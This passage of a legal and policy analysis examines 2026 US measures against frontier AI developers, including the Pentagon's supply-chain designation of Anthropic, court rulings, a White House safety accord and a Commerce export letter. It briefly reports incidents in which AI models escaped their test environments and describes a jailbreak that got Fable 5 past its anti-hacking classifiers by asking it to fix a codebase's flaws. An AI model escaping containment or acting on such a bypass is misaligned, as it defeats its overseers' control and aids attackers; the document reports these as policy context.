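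Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The court wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

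### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She mainly concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years while giving it high-level clearances, and no one there had recorded any supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth then accused the company of "a master class in arrogance," and the Pentagon complained in its risk memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

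The designation also violated due process, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. Lin thought this had led to a basic factual mistake. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo, feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. By the summer, the government no longer relied on the danger of remote interference. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, but had no evidence that Anthropic planned to.

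Lin held that section 3252 was about covert attacks by adversaries, which did not include openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the rules assigned the assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence office. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

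This is strong evidence of pretext, because an official who really expected a supplier to sabotage the military's software would not be about to sign another contract with it. The government's continued interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, also suggests pretext.

The ban on dealings by military contractors was the easiest part of the case because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. Justice Department lawyers also said in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he posted. She refused, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

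Anthropic lost its claim under *Youngstown* that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had cited some procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional power to give the order. The order was still unlawful as retaliation. But a president who had sound reasons and gave fair notice would have a good chance of winning if he told agencies to stop buying from developers with poor security.

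### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

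The case depended largely on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent, and the majority decided that it does not. It used dictionary definitions in which to "manipulate" can mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to "deny" can mean "to decline to grant or allow." It judged the risk by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case. On the majority's reading, a supplier that limits how the military may use a model can be a risk even if it is completely open about the limits.

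Katsas and Rao also deferred to the Pentagon on national security, and both had worried about AI's unpredictability at the May hearing. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same point, because every developer's model is a black box and the Pentagon was still buying from other developers.

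Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk merely for being willing to enforce its contract. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the law's legislative history also supports a narrower reading.

Henderson has the better argument. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of what comes before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage. The majority's definition also covers almost any software license that restricts what the customer may do, and it seems unlikely that Congress wanted to treat so many ordinary suppliers as security threats. The text partly supports the majority, because "any person" is clearly broader than "an adversary" and Congress put "maliciously" before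 only one of the verbs.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies cannot carry out Trump's ban, and military contractors may buy from Anthropic for their other business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

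On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases, but the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Since 2018, the full court had reversed similar panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases.

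### Excluding a supplier for poor security

The Pentagon's designation removed Anthropic from a market but did not order it to do anything to its weights, or even to drop its two restrictions. The company was left to decide whether to drop them to get back in. It kept them, even though it told the court that the full set of measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

Exclusion can make weights less secure, because the Pentagon can't apply section 1513's standards to a developer that has no Pentagon contract. The government would be removing one of the most capable developers from the only federal program expressly designed to protect model weights by contract.

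The threat of exclusion could still work if the Pentagon used it for security. If an audit found that a supplier kept its weights where foreign hackers could alter them, the 2018 law would apply even on Henderson's reading, because the hackers would be the kind of deceptive actors she had in mind. The Pentagon could avoid most of the mistakes Lin found by showing the company the audit, giving it time to fix the problem and excluding it only if it refused. A risk of theft alone is less certain to qualify, although the law mentions someone who might "extract data."

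Most suppliers would probably fix their servers rather than lose the Pentagon as a customer. They would also worry about losing other customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures before Lin blocked them in March. By then, one partner had also switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

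A developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through contractors, would risk little from an exclusion except its reputation. Hegseth's boycott could have hurt such a developer badly, because so many large American companies do some business with the military. But the government could not name a law that allowed the boycott.

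## The 2026 voluntary framework and the White House accord

Between June and December 2026, the Trump administration asked frontier AI developers to let the government test their models before release, to hire outside auditors and, according to news reports, to pause some of their research. It cited no law that would punish a company for refusing. Most of these requests concerned the harm models could do to others. Neither the June executive order nor the September accord requires anyone to protect model weights from theft.

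### What the June order asks for

The order Trump signed on June 2 grew out of Anthropic's April announcement that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration abandoned a draft from May. The signed order makes early government access to new models voluntary, which avoids the doubts Ball and Frazier had raised about using the Defense Production Act.

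*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409, makes it US policy in its first section to "protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries." Model weights fit that description well. But the government must do this "by working collaboratively with the private sector," and no later section requires an agency to write security standards for weights. Unlike Biden's reporting order, Trump's cites no particular statute as its basis, and it hardly needs one because it commands only federal officials.

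Section 3 gave those officials 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, decides after consulting other officials whether a model's score makes it a "covered frontier model." The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

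- ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help choose those partners, who would use the early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which developers could check for themselves. Trump's order tests hacking ability against a secret threshold, so developers have to ask whether their models meet it. Still, a test of hacking ability is better targeted than a test of size, because it can cover small models that are dangerous without covering large ones that aren't.

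The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk for the models themselves only as conditions on the government's access. These conditions protect a company's model while officials examine it, but don't cover how the company stores it the rest of the time. They are sensible, since the Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive model details could become a target for hackers.

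Most of the remaining sections are about defending other computers. Agencies must harden federal networks, and the Treasury Department must form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws. Under section 4, prosecutors are to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a thief who sent an AI agent into a developer's network to copy the weights. Bribing an engineer for the weights would break other laws, but section 4 doesn't make such cases a priority.

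### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what the section authorizes and does not itself prohibit such a requirement.

Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under the authority of section 3. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves the powers Congress has given them elsewhere. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it used an export letter ten days later to take two Anthropic models offline, so it did not violate section 3(c), although the letter was hard to reconcile with the order's spirit. Anthropic could not have sued under section 3(c) in any case, because the order ends with the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

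Section 3(c) also covers only "development, publication, release, or distribution." A rule requiring developers to keep their weights on isolated servers would not require a license for any of those activities. An agency could therefore issue such a rule without contradicting the order, but it would need statutory authority.

### The memorandum on data centers

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about getting the best AI models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It comes closer than the order to addressing theft. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry to improve the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. The service suggests this could mean sharing information, testing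 defenses together and giving companies technical support.

This help could be very valuable. RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach its highest security level, and the NSA may know which foreign group is trying to break into a company before the company does. But a developer can take the NSA's warnings and ignore its advice about storage. How much the agencies can help also depends on their existing budgets.

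### The August framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some things outsiders didn't know: which models it covered, who had access to the framework itself, and whether a developer that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration to ask about the framework.

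There are good reasons to keep the cyber test secret. A developer's rivals or foreign hackers who knew exactly which attacks the NSA was testing for could learn something about the agency's own methods. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, so the government could publish how a company applies, how long it waits and how it can object, while keeping the test questions classified.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the framework includes terms on weight security. It may well, since officials choosing trusted partners for a powerful hacking model would want to know how those partners would protect it. Any such terms would apply only to companies that accept them.

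### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reprints long passages. The signers were:

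- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, chief executive
- Google: Sundar Pichai, chief executive
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive
- Nvidia, a chipmaker: Jensen Huang, chief executive
- OpenAI: Greg Brockman, president
- xAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX: Elon Musk

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Their data centers run models for other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of what a thief would want to steal is on servers whose owners made no promise.

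Each signer agreed to "four layers of controls and audits." The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes each layer.

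None of the four layers mentions model weights, theft or espionage. The first mentions "cybersecurity," but the word refers to what a model might do to someone else's computers. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this requirement to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI escaped their test environments. The accord was written to address that kind of model behavior, not foreign espionage. An auditor examining a company's monitoring might notice that its weights were badly protected, but could complete the audit without checking how they were protected.

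The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." In the accord, the companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published a schedule that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

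| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying |

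The schedule makes it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, at least on the first three items. It is much looser about results, because it sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit, and each company sets its own minimum standards. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

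A company could read "technical safety controls" to include protection against theft, and the auditors could then check that protection. But a company could also leave its storage out of the plan without breaking any promise.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The administration's requests went furthest in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help break encryption. CAISI is a Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers.

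On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither company publicly confirmed or denied the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had reportedly told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet."

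In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, describes a Reuters report from the same day that cited two unnamed sources. According to them, Anthropic had paused such research in October and Google had nearly stopped its own in November. OpenAI had also paused, according to an earlier news report. If these reports are right, the NSA got three of the world's richest companies to stop or nearly stop a promising line of research without issuing an order.

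Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, so the episode is relevant to weight security. The government thought the companies might not be able to keep a dangerous discovery safe and had no power to make them improve their security, so it asked them not to make the discovery. Confining the work to a small team is also a security measure, similar to the limits on access that RAND recommends for weights, but it protects one research topic rather than the models that could repeat the research.

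The NSA is considering more permanent restrictions. The proposals Reuters described would require government security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, let the NSA see significant findings first, and limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption with AI. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) calls the restrictions "sweeping." Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports that technology companies and independent experts replied that limits on research would damage national security. Their objection is understandable, since someone has to find weaknesses before anyone can fix them.

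To turn these requests into rules, the government will need a statute. Export controls already cover some tools for breaking encryption, so the Commerce Department could probably restrict what foreign researchers and customers see. Those controls would not justify requiring an American citizen to get a clearance for private research in California. Classifying the findings wouldn't normally work either, because the findings belong to the companies. The government could impose the requirements by contract on any company willing to sign one.

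### Whether a company can say no

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. His argument relies on the order of events:

1. On June 2, Trump's order disclaimed any mandatory licensing.
2. On June 12, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's models, and the public lost access to them.
3. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news."
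4. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release.

In Conner's view, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and understood what might happen if it refused. The administration then controlled who got a powerful model and when, as a licensing agency would, but without published standards or a right to appeal. He worries that a president could show favoritism, for instance by secretly letting one political party use a new model before an election, or by holding back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in.

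OpenAI's own statement is strong evidence that it delayed its release at the government's request, but the evidence that it was afraid is circumstantial. A company may also cooperate because it wants government customers or thinks a gradual release is wise. Conner's broader claim has gained support since he made it, however. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime." The timing also supports Conner, though he doesn't emphasize it. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 more than a month before the framework was finished, so the practice of asking permission predates the framework.

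"Licensing" still overstates the arrangement in one respect, because a developer that ignored the NSA would not have broken any law, unlike a company that releases a drug without a license. The government would have to use another power against the developer. Export controls are the obvious candidate, and the June letter made that threat believable.

An informal system like this is also hard to challenge in court. Judges normally review only final decisions, and an official's phone call asking for a few more weeks doesn't count as a final decision. A company could argue that officials had used threats to suppress its speech, which the Supreme Court unanimously held unconstitutional in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). But it would have to prove the threat, and by suing it would risk losing the goodwill it needs from the administration for its next release. Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's blacklisting,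 but by then it had relatively little of the administration's goodwill left to lose.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

Officials could in principle use the same kind of pressure to make developers guard their weights, by signaling that models from poorly protected laboratories would wait longer for approval. But pressure works better on releases than on security, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model, while the government has to inspect its servers to find out whether they are isolated. A company that has informally agreed to improve its security can therefore do half the work and say it is finished.

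### The case for asking

The administration's own explanation is mostly economic. The Federal Register text rejects "overly burdensome regulation" that would stifle innovation, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord came out, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

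Speed and flexibility are better arguments for the approach than dislike of rules. The administration apparently had a framework about two months after the order, whereas TSA had not finished its pipeline rule five years after the Colonial attack. The NSA can also change a secret threshold whenever models improve, without asking for public comments.

Some of the subject matter is secret. A public rulemaking on which mathematical results endanger encryption would show foreign intelligence services where to look. VandeHei also argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. It can start immediately if companies cooperate, while a new regulator would have to hire people who could earn much more at the companies they regulated.

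A request is also legally safe. If companies do what a president asks, there is no order for the courts to strike down, as there was when Truman seized the steel mills.

These are good reasons for the cryptography request, where the government needed a quick and quiet answer from a few companies, but they are less convincing for weight security. Speed and secrecy matter less there because isolated storage takes years to build and the general standards for it are already public. Companies mostly need a reason to spend the money. The Congressional Research Service also noted that a voluntary system leaves a gap because major developers can decline to take part. Those with the weakest security have the most reason to decline, since a visiting NSA team could expose it.

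### Punishing a broken promise

A promise can become enforceable even if no law required the company to make it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that said they followed a voluntary privacy program but didn't.

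In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce the accord in the same way. The accord's wording supports this argument, because in it the companies said their controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A company that falsely announced in January that it had hired an outside auditor would risk FTC enforcement.

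Most other breaches would be harder to prove. Whether a control is "robust" is a matter of opinion. The December deadlines come from a White House statement, so the FTC would prefer to find a company repeating them in its own name. Most importantly, the accord contains no promise to protect weights, so the FTC can't punish a company for breaking one.

The FTC might be more interested in what developers say elsewhere. Several publish safety policies that describe how they guard their weights. If a company told business customers that it kept its weights in isolated storage when hundreds of employees could copy them to a laptop, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case.

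The fine might be small, because the FTC generally can't impose civil penalties for a first deception of this kind, though it can negotiate payments. In August 2026 it finalized settlements totaling $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026). A payment of that size would be trivial for a frontier developer.

The settlement's terms could matter far more. In data security cases, the FTC often makes the company run a full security program and pay for outside assessments every two years, typically for 20 years. Each later violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. A similar order against a developer that had lied about its storage would legally require it to secure its model weights, without a new statute and even if it had no federal contract. The order would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw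 out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to have "reasonable" data security, because the company couldn't tell what it had to do.

It would also bind only that one company, and other developers could protect themselves by promising less, since a company that publishes nothing about its security hasn't deceived anyone. Aggressive enforcement might therefore lead to fewer promises rather than better security. The FTC can also allege unfairness, which doesn't require a broken promise. But it has to show substantial harm to consumers, and the theft of model weights mostly harms the developer and national security.

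The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has tended to be cautious about AI cases. In 2024 he dissented when the agency issued an order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the FTC canceled the order after he became chair. By September 2026 he had become tougher, and news outlets reported a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly concerns agents that escaped their test environments and the handling of consumer data, not theft of model weights. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the December deadlines, so he helped obtain the promises his agency might enforce.

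That could make him keen to enforce them or reluctant to embarrass the president. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, observe that greater presidential control has made FTC enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. Congress can also check the agency. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticizes a theory of deception by AI developers that the FTC proposed in July, and notes that Congress cut the agency's powers after it tried in 1978 to limit television ads for sugary foods.

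Securities law covers promises to investors. Its fraud rules apply to publicly traded companies, which include Meta, Nvidia, Google's parent company and, since November 2026, Anthropic. They also apply when a private company such as OpenAI sells shares. An investor who sues must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that the investor lost money because of it.

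The closest precedent is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. In 2024 a federal judge allowed fraud claims over the company's online description of its security practices to proceed but dismissed most of the rest of the case. The SEC dropped what remained in 2025. The accord alone is too vague to support a similar claim, since courts usually find that no reasonable investor would rely on phrases like "robust internal controls". A detailed and false account of how a company stores its model weights could support one, especially if a theft then lowered the share price.

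Companies can reduce this risk too by warning investors that someone might steal their weights. Such a warning doesn't excuse a lie about existing defenses, but an honest company with poor security is generally safe from this risk.

### The developer that declines

The developer with no federal contract, which keeps its weights in Virginia, did not sign the accord, so it doesn't have to hire an auditor by December 31. It can decline to show the NSA its next model, and it can continue any cryptography research it has been doing.

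A company whose models are good at hacking takes a risk if it declines to cooperate. The Commerce Department could send it an export letter, a possibility it would have to consider before announcing a release date. But cooperating and waiting the full 30 days would not make its weights any harder to steal. The NSA might offer to test its defenses under Memorandum 11, and the company would be wise to accept, but it could stop the test at any time and ignore the results.

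An AI company's legal position would change mainly if it made claims about its own security. If it advertised isolated storage to win a bank's business but never built it, the FTC could put it under a 20-year order to protect its weights properly. A competitor with the same servers that had made no such claims could leave them unchanged.

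## The 2026 export letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The letter worked much faster than the earlier orders and rules on AI, but it did not require Anthropic to protect the models' weights. Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, before a court could decide whether it was legal.

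### Three days of public access

On June 9, Anthropic released both models, which are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software against hackers. Fable 5 was for the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

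Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the classifiers. Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. It says it asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only as a last resort. Anthropic did not mention a refusal in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It called the dispute a misunderstanding and complained that the government had offered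 only verbal evidence.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The main requirement covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

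The letter did not restrict American customers, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, lost access to the two models while evaluating them.

### How serious the flaw was

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon." Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official gave a broader reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks. That reason would apply to any model this good at hacking, with or without a jailbreak.

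Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known. When it later tested other models on the same code, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

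Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but its claims are specific enough for outsiders to check. The government did not publish its evidence. If Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, a foreign intelligence service could still get anything useful in the Amazon report despite the block on Fable 5.

The government had a better argument about future jailbreaks. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. A narrow bypass within three days of release might reasonably have made officials nervous, though it doesn't show that a universal one was close.

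Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These statements are hard to reconcile without CAISI's results.

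### How the control ended

Company staff and officials met almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

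On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

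Although Commerce's letter had ended the license requirement, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, and Anthropic continued to consult the government about adding more. Commerce therefore kept part of its control by agreement.

### Letters to a single company

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect on arrival, without a published draft or public comments, and usually stays private. Just Security explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic named no buyer and covered every foreigner in the world.

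The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review applications for export licenses. Kessler testified that they had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and were not required to. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

Four House members from both parties had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. Among other things, they asked about the two legal grounds the export letter cited, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access.

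### The law on emerging technologies

The first ground was section 4817 of title 50, part of ECRA, the 2018 export control statute. The section lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The section, whose text FindLaw reproduces, works in two steps. First, the president leads several departments in identifying such technologies, a process that must "include a notice and comment period." Second, Commerce controls the technologies they identify. It may use interim controls, which can include telling a particular company that it needs an export license.

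The second step helps Lutnick considerably, because Congress expressly approved the use of is-informed letters. But Commerce can use them only for technologies that have gone through the first step, and it has not shown that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. Its lawyers could point to a 2018 notice in which BIS listed many broad fields of possible emerging technologies, including AI, and asked for comments on which technologies within them deserved controls. But BIS did not identify any such technologies in the notice, which it published eight years before the two models existed.

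Kessler's testimony makes this weakness worse. BIS may well be able to send an ordinary is-informed letter without consulting other departments, but section 4817 first requires an interagency process to identify what should be controlled. When Commerce sets the level of control, it must also consider which countries face export restrictions and who the end users are. A license requirement that treats Canada the same as North Korea suggests that Commerce gave these factors little consideration.

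### The rule on military intelligence

The second ground, section 744.22 of the export regulations, does not require the identification process. The section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a country under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran or North Korea.

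The rule defines a military-intelligence end use narrowly, to cover work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment in support of an intelligence organization. But BIS can also act if the item might reach the organization itself, whatever the intended use. The rule names Russia's GRU, which has a long record of hacking and would obviously be interested in a model that finds software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives this concern some factual basis.

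The harder question is how a risk involving about ten countries can justify requiring licenses for everyone else. Commerce could answer that website users can hide who they are, so a Russian officer might sign up as a Dutch student. This is a fair point, but the officer could just as easily sign up as an American student, and the letter didn't restrict American users. Semafor reported a more specific concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A letter about that company would have fit the rule much better.

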